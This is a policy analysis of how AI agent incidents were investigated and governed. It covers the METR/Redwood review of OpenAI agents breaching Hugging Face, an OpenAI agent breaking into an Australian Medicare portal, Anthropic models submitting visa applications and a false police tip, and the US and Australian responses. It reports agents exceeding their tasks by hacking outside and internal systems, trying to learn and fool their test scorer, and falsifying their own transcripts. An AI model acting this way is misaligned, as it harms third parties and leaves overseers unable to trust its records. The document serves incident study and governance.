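OpenAI agreed terms with the reviewers on 29 July, nine days after it linked its agents to the breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists those terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

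OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment and how the agents worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

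The reviewers received a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The reviewers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI said its own researchers were also blocked from using.

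OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a high-level description of the review's scope and terms. Citing intellectual property, it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. It also commented on drafts, and the reviewers made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. METR states on the first page that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That statement is a useful safeguard, but it relies on METR's judgement of what was important.

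METR wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders after serious incidents. It admits that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An NTSB investigator has much less reason to worry about losing access, because an airline that dislikes one report can't refuse to take part in the next investigation.

### What the agents did and why

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be breached in the way the test requires.

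The agents quickly worked out how to generate the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and that stealing answer keys was a lesser motive.

The evidence for this motive is decent but not conclusive. The reviewers had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, but 89 as also wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. The reviewers didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents'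 search for material that would help with their tasks, including solutions. The difference affects what a company should fix, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that wants to trick the scorer.

The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. In one exchange, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another agent, which was probably taking part in the hacking, vetoed the idea as social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

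Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. METR caught the model making mistakes, such as leaving a lot of data out of a draft chart, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. A public agency would probably have faced the same problem. The agency could have used another company's model, but then OpenAI would have had to trust a competitor's system with its data.

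### How the account changed

Early reports, such as FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*, described the culprit as a single agent driven by several models. A month later, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) put the number of agents at about 700, where people had assumed one or two. The list of victims also grew. At the end of July, Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agent had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal. OpenAI later said that its models had entered accounts on four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

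The reviewers' understanding changed just as much between visits. OpenAI had originally planned for two days.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Where it left the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unable to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Aware that they had only a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Confident that they had the vast majority of it |

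On 3 August the reviewers asked for a broader set of data, but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would have taken much longer. During the second visit, the reviewers tested the size of the gaps by taking 15 messages about the attack from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. They found the writer in only three cases. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the activity. It then supplied the larger set of data and invited the reviewers back.

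The reviewers learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, an agent had faked the record of a command or its result. The examples they found were small tests and easy to spot. The reviewers also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that handed out work to hundreds of others. If the review had ended after two days, the public would have received a much weaker and perhaps misleading report.

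The caveats gave the reviewers some leverage. They had no power to demand the missing transcripts, but they could say publicly that most of the activity was missing, which would have made the review less useful to OpenAI. Microsoft had a similar reason to correct its blog post before the Cyber Safety Review Board reported. But OpenAI may simply have wanted a better answer, and METR praises OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming.

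### What the scope left out

The most serious omission was an attack on OpenAI by its own agents. On 19 July, six days after the review period ended, they gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and access to credentials for several internal systems (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI treats its agents' activity against its own systems as separate because that activity did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. It told METR that it ended the review period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day.

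The review excluded the 19 July compromise, which happened the week after the break-in and so couldn't have caused it. But the earlier activity contributed to the compromise, because some of the agents on 19 July used keys and code that other agents had left behind. The compromise also set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its role in the Hugging Face breach.

The exclusion also weakened the reviewers' evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but it couldn't check because it had no transcripts from 19 July.

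The agreement also left out how the agents had come to behave this way. A day before agreeing to the terms, METR had published its view that a full investigation should include whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. It acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Under OpenAI's seventh question, the reviewers could consider whether the test was partly to blame, but OpenAI's training methods were off limits.

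OpenAI discloses that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that during some of this training, agents had unintended access to a message board and the internet. The training was worth examining because the model may have learned during it that such boards were useful. The reviewers couldn't test this, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's explanation.

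Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists other topics the investigation left out, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of the company's own investigation. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI had also brought in the security company CrowdStrike, but as an expert assisting its outside lawyers, much as Green recommends.

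### Objections and inquiries

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to OpenAI (Reuters, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). They asked for the logs and an account of any negligence by the company. OpenAI's reply pointed to a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports and the METR and Redwood review, according to Casar's follow-up letter.

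That was a poor answer to the question about negligence, because OpenAI and the reviewers had agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or its response. The Office of Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) records that on 2 September he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation, complained that OpenAI had not released the logs, and set a new deadline of 15 September. OpenAI had a reasonable case against publishing everything, since the logs contain working attack methods and other people's credentials, but it could have offered to let congressional staff read them in private.

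Two senators sent letters about the breach on 9 September. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation through the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which he chairs. He sent OpenAI 16 questions, demanded company records and set a deadline of 1 October (Reuters, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*).

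Hawley used the review's findings on the scale of the attack but complained that the reviewers could not query the main model and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. He accused the company of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. OpenAI's account of 27 June partly supports him, because the company's responders knew about the message board and let the test run. The account doesn't establish that they foresaw an attack on another company, and MeriTalk notes that METR's assessment did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the unauthorised behaviour.

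Casar and Blumenthal belonged to the minority party in their chambers, so they could ask for documents but had no practical way to compel them. Hawley was better placed to do so because he chaired a Senate subcommittee, and Senate committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. Another Republican chairman, Andy Ogles of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, had written to OpenAI on 31 July in a milder tone. Ogles (2026) looked forward to working with industry on the security of test environments, but worried that the guardrails on AI models could stop defenders from using the models to investigate attacks.

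Police and state attorneys general have powers that depend less on which party controls Congress. Police can seize records with a warrant, though the question of intent would make a criminal case difficult. Attorneys general can usually demand documents and testimony under consumer-protection law without suspecting a crime, but they would have to connect the breach to that law, perhaps by arguing that the company had misled customers about its safety practices. OpenAI's list of the outside parties involved in its response includes lawyers, CrowdStrike, the reviewers, Hugging Face and the maker of the package service, but no police force or regulator.

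On 30 July a coalition of AI policy and research organisations asked the White House for an independent investigation with outside auditors, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the reviewers, for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted a neutral investigator with the same access as the NTSB and control over its own report, imposed by law if companies wouldn't agree to it.

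### What the invitation achieved and what it cost

The reviewers published four weeks after agreeing to the terms, while the Cyber Safety Review Board spent seven months on its Microsoft review. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood the agents' unedited reasoning, which companies seldom show to outsiders, and raised the rate limits on its models so that they could analyse the reasoning faster. OpenAI's researchers answered questions during a busy period and would probably have been more guarded with the FBI.

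The review also disclosed information that OpenAI did not. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, another post on LessWrong, criticises the company's technical report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from employees. METR and Redwood published a good deal of the models' reasoning, which developers elsewhere can use to look for similar behaviour in their own agents.

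An agency might have matched this investigation if it had employed people as skilled as Cotra, Greenblatt and Wijk and had the legal right to see the same data. Few agencies have both, so the invitation was probably the fastest way to get a competent outside account. METR calls it an excellent precedent for investigating misbehaviour by AI systems, but it is a much weaker precedent for investigating AI companies, because OpenAI decided which of its own actions the outsiders could examine.

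Relying on OpenAI's consent worked best for understanding the agents, which both the company and the public wanted, and worked badly for questions that could embarrass the company or expose it to a lawsuit. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have had a good reason, such as a belief that the agents couldn't get out. Nobody from outside had the authority to ask them during the review, and OpenAI was still examining its own procedures for such incidents when it published its report.

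## The Australian Medicare portal breach: a parliament, a cyber agency and a review board

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its old test and training records for similar behaviour. By mid-August it had found an earlier break-in at a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The break-in did little damage, but because the victim was a government, ministers, an intelligence agency and a parliament all had reasons to question the company.

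### What the agent reached

The agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 18 June 2026 in the United States (early on 19 June in Australia).

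The agent found it could give the server commands through the portal's public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI described what the agent saw as aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

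OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or passwords. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this in nearly the same words on 18 September, while Services Australia's staff were still checking the logs. But the claim is probably right, because ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that the portal doesn't hold individual records. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still said there was no sign that anyone's personal details had got out.

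The government's account of other websites was less reliable. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in September that the agent's dealings with three other sites, including the health institute's, appeared to be "entirely normal". The agent may have obtained only public information from the institute, but it also tried to get non-public information, which wasn't normal. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, at at least five federal and state government websites.

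### Who found out, and in what order

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach occurred. At 2.42 am it emailed an inbox that members of the public use to report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until a routine check the following afternoon.

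OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government added to it. Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and rated the incident as low impact. At 5.26 that afternoon it told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also runs the country's cyber defence, and took the portal offline about half an hour later. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email.

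The AI specialists became involved late because Services Australia was treating the breach as a cyber incident. On 19 September a ministerial aide asked Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, whether it had involved the AI Safety Institute. He said it had not, explaining that his staff had been making sure they had the breach "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective". The aide suggested briefing the institute early the next week, since people would ask when it had been told. Neither mentioned that the institute might help explain why an AI agent had broken into a server.

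The Paris School would have expected this. Government staff already turn to ASD about intrusions, so nobody had to declare a threat to the nation to bring it in.

| Body | What it is | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Civilian agency that owned the portal | Confirmed the flaw, closed the portal, reviewed the logs |
| ASD | Intelligence and cyber defence agency | Contacted OpenAI and helped with a forensic investigation |
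| National Cyber Security Coordinator | Official who coordinates the response to major incidents | Took part in the government's review |
| AI Safety Institute | Civilian body in the industry department | Took part in the government's review |
| Australian Federal Police | National police force | Opened no investigation |
| Privacy regulator | Independent civilian regulator | Had no named role in the government's review |
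| Joint Select Committee on AI | Members of both houses of parliament | Questioned OpenAI and Anthropic |

Marles had said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and Albanese said investigators would consider a referral to the police. The police later told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The site compiled that article partly with AI from other reports, so the details deserve some caution. If the account is accurate, the explanation is odd, since the government was the victim and could have made the report itself.

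The privacy regulator's absence is easier to understand. Organisations have to notify it when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm, and the agent apparently didn't reach any personal information.

### What the hearing added

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to testify before the parliamentary committee on 6 October. Chief executive Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon began by apologizing and said the company had learned to tell people about a breach even when it had only partial information.

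OpenAI had already blamed the delay on the time it took to check the facts. Kwon added that the company had been trying to develop a standard for when to notify anyone, which means it didn't have one when it found the breach. He also said Altman hadn't known about the breach when he met Marles in early September, although others at OpenAI had. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports both answers, along with the companies' acknowledgement that they could choose whether to notify the authorities.

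Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A reporting law would not have removed this dependence on OpenAI, because a company can report only what it finds, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach.

Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic said it had found no similar cases on Australian government systems, and told the committee it would already notify the authorities within days. These commitments were easy to make because nobody had yet drafted a deadline or penalty.

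Parliament broadcast the hearing. Australian committees can also take evidence in private, which would suit questions about how the attack worked, but press reports of the hearing don't mention a private session. The public questioning worked well for establishing dates and responsibility. Somebody would need to read the model's transcripts to explain why it kept going after the portal refused it, and nothing in the reported exchanges suggests that committee members had done so.

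The government gave Parliament more information in November, when Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released emails and text messages at Senator Fatima Payman's request. The messages show who knew what and when, and that McDonald planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Keeping quiet until a flaw is closed is ordinary security practice, but the portal had been offline since 15 September and the government didn't tell the public until 24 September.

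### The Cyber Incident Review Board

On 4 May 2026, about six weeks before the breach, the Australian government set up a Cyber Incident Review Board to investigate such events without assigning blame. The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board modeled on version disbanded in US* reports that the minister, Tony Burke, appointed seven people to it. The Cyber Security Act 2024 provides for the board, so a minister couldn't abolish it by memo.

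According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Cyber Incident Review Board*, four parties can refer an incident to the Board in writing: the minister for cyber security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, an affected organisation or a Board member. Rules in the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) require the Board to consider every referral and decide whether to hold a review. Under the Act, an incident qualifies if it involved novel methods or seriously concerned the public, even if it wasn't very damaging. The main limit on the Board's independence is that the minister must approve the terms of reference for each review.

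The Board first asks for information. If an organisation involved in the incident doesn't cooperate, the chair can require it to produce documents, and refusing can bring a civil penalty. The US board had no such power. A demand for records held in California would still be harder to enforce than one for records in Canberra. The Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) also covers legal privilege and when courts may admit material an organisation gave the Board, and it prohibits disclosure of draft reports. Before publishing the final report, the Board must remove sensitive material, including confidential commercial information and information that could harm national security, but ministers receive that material.

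There is no public sign that anyone referred the Medicare breach to the Board, though Services Australia or any Board member could have done so. The breach was a plausible candidate because it was new in kind and caused a political row. However, the Board must consider severity and scale when deciding which incidents to review first, and a breach of a few files of statistics wouldn't rank high. It also has to wait until the response to an incident is over before starting a review. The government may have seen no need for the Board once Albanese had commissioned his own review.

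His department, known as PM&C, led that review with Services Australia, ASD, the Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute, so they were examining their own response. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* cover reporting rules, information sharing within government, AI companies' duties, the adequacy of the law and the security of government networks. They don't cover why OpenAI's model behaved as it did, or why OpenAI's monitoring missed it in June. The Board could have asked both questions and demanded documents from the company. The only known investigation of the model's behaviour was OpenAI's.

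The review took less than seven weeks, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The government did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A review by the Board would probably have taken much longer, but the public could have read most of it.

### Is it easier to tell the intelligence agency?

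Australia introduced limited-use protection in late 2024 because companies under attack had become wary of giving ASD information that it might pass to a regulator. The protection covers information that an organisation voluntarily gives ASD about a cyber incident it has suffered. ASD may share this information only for permitted purposes, such as responding to the incident. A regulator that receives it can't use it to take civil or regulatory action against the organisation, and courts generally can't admit it as evidence against the organisation.

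Even with this protection, police can use the information to investigate a crime, and a regulator can demand the same facts under its own powers. The company must still make any reports that other laws require.

A company that has just lost its customers' data would probably find it easier to call ASD first than the privacy regulator, which can seek penalties. But the Cyber Security Act similarly protects information that companies provide to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who works in the home affairs department. The law therefore makes it easier for companies to talk to the people handling the emergency, whether or not those people work for an intelligence agency.

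The existing protection offered OpenAI much less, because it is for the victim of an incident and OpenAI's agent had caused this one. Apparently to fill this gap, the rapid review recommended exploring protections for AI developers that report incidents and near-misses, "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". OpenAI wrote to the server's owner, and ASD had to contact the company six days later, so OpenAI's behaviour provides no evidence that the existing protection attracts developers either.

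If Parliament extends the protection to developers, it will have to decide which agencies can receive protected reports. ASD has a good claim to be one of them. It can trace an intrusion and warn other targets, and its annual threat report in October already listed the unintended actions of AI agents as a new source of threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. But ASD is a poor fit for control incidents that involve no hacking. If developers were protected only when they reported to ASD, they would have a reason to delay reporting to a civilian regulator. Giving reports to either body the same protection would remove that reason.

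### The laws Australia plans to write

The government announced a civilian AI safety regulator on 10 November. AI companies will have to report hacks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*. Albanese said the regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. The government is also considering whether to require companies to let outsiders evaluate their models. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so reporting a breach like this one was still voluntary in early December 2026. OpenAI will face no criminal penalty for the Medicare breach.

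The review also asked officials to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model does something harmful and the company didn't take reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that any person intended the break-in. Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

The offence could undermine the protection for developers who report. A company's best evidence that it took reasonable steps is its record of earlier alerts and near-misses, but prosecutors could use the same record to convict it if staff ignored those warnings, so its lawyers would want to control the record from the first day. Parliament could reduce the problem by barring prosecutors from using a prompt report as evidence but letting them obtain the underlying logs with a warrant. Investigators would then be more likely to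 hear about a breach within days, and a company that had ignored its own alerts could still be prosecuted.

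## The US Super Intelligence Force: incident reporting led by intelligence and defence officials

On 4 October 2026, five weeks before Australia announced its civilian AI regulator, President Trump confirmed that his director of national intelligence would lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI. It coordinates the administration's AI policy, and one of its main tasks is to decide how companies report incidents. Few governments have so openly put security officials in charge of incident reporting.

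### Four leaders and a 120-day deadline

Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs the task force. He was a Wall Street lawyer, led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and then ran the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan. The Senate confirmed him as director only in July, and AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry. But the commission he led makes listed companies disclose bad news to investors, and that experience may be more useful for incident reporting than a career in intelligence.

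Three other officials lead the task force with him. Emil Michael, the defence under secretary for research and engineering, is a vice chair. Andrew Ferguson is from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and enforces competition law. Scott Kupor is from the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

The day before the announcement, Clayton argued to the Wall Street Journal for treating AI as a national security issue. "Not being first increases the identified and unidentified risks, particularly from our adversaries," he said, in remarks quoted by AFP. He added that being first would make the United States better able to deal with those risks.

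This argument is about staying ahead of China and barely concerns incidents. It could even be a reason not to investigate them thoroughly, since a company may have to stop training a model during an investigation. Clayton could answer that American officials will hear about new kinds of failure sooner if the leading companies are American. In the Copenhagen School's terms, he is making an unusual securitizing move, because the threat he describes is falling behind, and the response to it is to restrict American companies as little as possible.

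The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on risks in cyber security, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", which would presumably cover most control incidents. The White House said the meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

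### The first case: visa applications and a false murder tip

The task force's first case dates from 9 October, six days before its charter, when Anthropic published a report on unintended things its Claude models had done to other people's websites during training and testing. Anthropic found most of them by reviewing transcripts from July onwards. It started with cyber tests, then widened the search to any test in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic said it had found nothing as severe as the break-ins it disclosed over the summer. In most of the new cases, Claude couldn't finish a task as set and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

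One model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form but couldn't use it, so it found the real form online and submitted that. Anthropic didn't name the agency. The State Department separately said that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 applications for temporary visas through the department's live website. The department didn't process them because all 20 were incomplete. The model hadn't hacked anything. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, treats the practice form and the visa applications as one episode, which is plausible, but Anthropic's report doesn't confirm it.

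It isn't clear when the model filed the 20 visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a State Department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, puts them all between May and August 2026. If the official is right, Anthropic took more than a year to notice most of them. An outside investigator with the server logs could quickly establish the dates.

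The dates of the false tip to the Philadelphia police are better established. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was an appeal for information about an unsolved murder. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

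Anthropic contacted the task force on 9 October. In a statement the same day, the task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. It also called Anthropic's incidents the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*).

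"Fraudulent" is a strong word for a form that a model filled in on the wrong website. It fits the false police tip better, but fraud normally requires a person who meant to deceive, and Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content. The same statement cited Anthropic's assurance that the activity had stopped. So on the first day the task force took an accusatory tone towards Anthropic while relying on it for the facts.

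The demand for immediate disclosure would also have addressed only a small part of the delay. The police learned of the tip 81 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic was unaware of the tip for the first 72 days, then knew about it for nine days without telling the police. A strict deadline could have removed most of those nine days. Shortening the other 72 would require a duty to monitor test agents as they work, which the demand did not include.

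Clayton later said, according to MeriTalk, that the task force had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. That was reasonable advice for some of the cases in Anthropic's report, in which Claude had exploited basic software flaws to run commands. But the Philadelphia website didn't need a patch, because its spam filter had worked.

### What the task force can make a company do

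The October statement said that notifying and repairing were "not optional" but, as PJ Media pointed out, it named no penalties. The task force has no known power of its own to fine a company or demand its records. On 17 October Clayton used the visa case to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that reporting to it wasn't yet a legal duty.

However, the task force can draw on other agencies' powers. The FTC can investigate companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, and the Pentagon can stop buying from a supplier. Clayton's own office coordinates intelligence and doesn't regulate companies, so much of his influence over them depends on the president's support.

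The Commerce Department, which has nobody among the four leaders, had used a much stronger power on 12 June. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, had reportedly prompted the order. The department later let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

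The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Just Security wrote that the legal authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter cited that act's provision on interim controls for emerging technologies. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the order fits the export rules, partly because the department has said that a technology isn't released just because someone could access it.

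Outsiders had little chance to review the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told Congress that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the government's testing centre, now called CAISSI, S&P Global reported. The 2018 act also exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual legal rules for challenging federal agencies in court.

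In practice the company and the department negotiated. In the letter ending the controls, quoted in the Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases, and to inform it of "any malicious activity". Anthropic had therefore accepted a kind of reporting duty three months before the task force existed, although "malicious" may not cover an agent that misbehaves without bad intent. The episode also makes the October statement more threatening than its text suggests. No penalty for ignoring the task force has been published, but companies know that another part of the government once took a competitor's best products off the market in a day.

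### Who is supposed to receive a report

At the October meeting, the task force asked Michael to design the system companies will use to report incidents. According to Stan, the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In November he was still describing progress on national standards for it.

The day after that first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published the voluntary guidance that defines a control incident. The task force wants to hear about almost anything that goes wrong with an advanced model, while the guidance concentrates on agents that overstep their limits. It has three practices on reporting, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. They leave a company with several recipients:

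| Who receives it | What the company reports | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations whose systems the agent entered or used, even on the way to another target | Timelines and transcripts for their responders | Voluntary under the guidance, though other laws or contracts may require notice |
| CISA and law enforcement | Cybersecurity incidents | Only where existing law requires it |
| CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Control incidents and near-misses, with an explanation of what the agent did | Voluntary |
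| The public | Details of the incident, where appropriate | Voluntary, unless a law requires disclosure |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incidents involving a company's models | Demanded in October, with no stated penalty |

Under this scheme, Anthropic would probably have had no duty to report the Philadelphia tip to CISA, because Claude didn't break into anything. The guidance would have called for Anthropic to tell the police. Anthropic could then have chosen to send CAISSI and the NSA an account of why Claude invented a witness. CAISSI could use that account to design a test for other models. The NSA's use for it is less clear, because a spam filter had already caught the message.

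The guidance is better on this point than much of the public debate about AI incidents. It includes two provisions that a safety investigator would want. Companies that report voluntarily should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the reasons for them, rather than only listing the systems it compromised. They should also set up a channel for outsiders to report problems, so that a maintainer bothered by a company's test agent would know where to write.

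But the NSA described the guidance more narrowly in its announcement. NSA (2026) defined control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", a condition the guidance doesn't set. Its three examples, forbidden network activity, taking data out and breaking into systems, all came from computer security. It called the guidance particularly crucial for people who protect national security systems and defence contractors. The announcement doesn't change the guidance, and a signals-intelligence agency naturally addresses its usual readers. Still, a company that relied on the NSA's description might not report an agent that nearly escaped, which is the kind of near-miss the guidance is meant to cover.

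The guidance recommends that companies share details with the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, but leaves each company to judge what is appropriate. If CAISSI and the NSA do not share the reports they receive, other developers will learn only what the company decides to publish. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

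### Leniency for victims and warnings for developers

At its meeting on 12 November, the task force discussed how to get critical infrastructure companies, such as banks and energy suppliers, to report cyber-attacks and weaknesses in their systems "without fear of legal consequences", according to CNA, citing an administration spokesperson. A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire in December.

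This leniency is consistent with the October warnings because it applies to victims of attacks, whereas the warnings were for AI developers. Clayton said in October, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Australia's limited-use protection makes the same distinction.

This distinction fails when a critical infrastructure company also operates the AI agent that caused the damage. For example, an AI agent run by a bank might damage both the bank's payment system and a supplier's. The bank would be told that it can report without fear because it is a critical infrastructure company, but also that it is responsible because it operates the agent. Its lawyers would want to know which rule applied before letting anyone call the government, so the call would probably be late.

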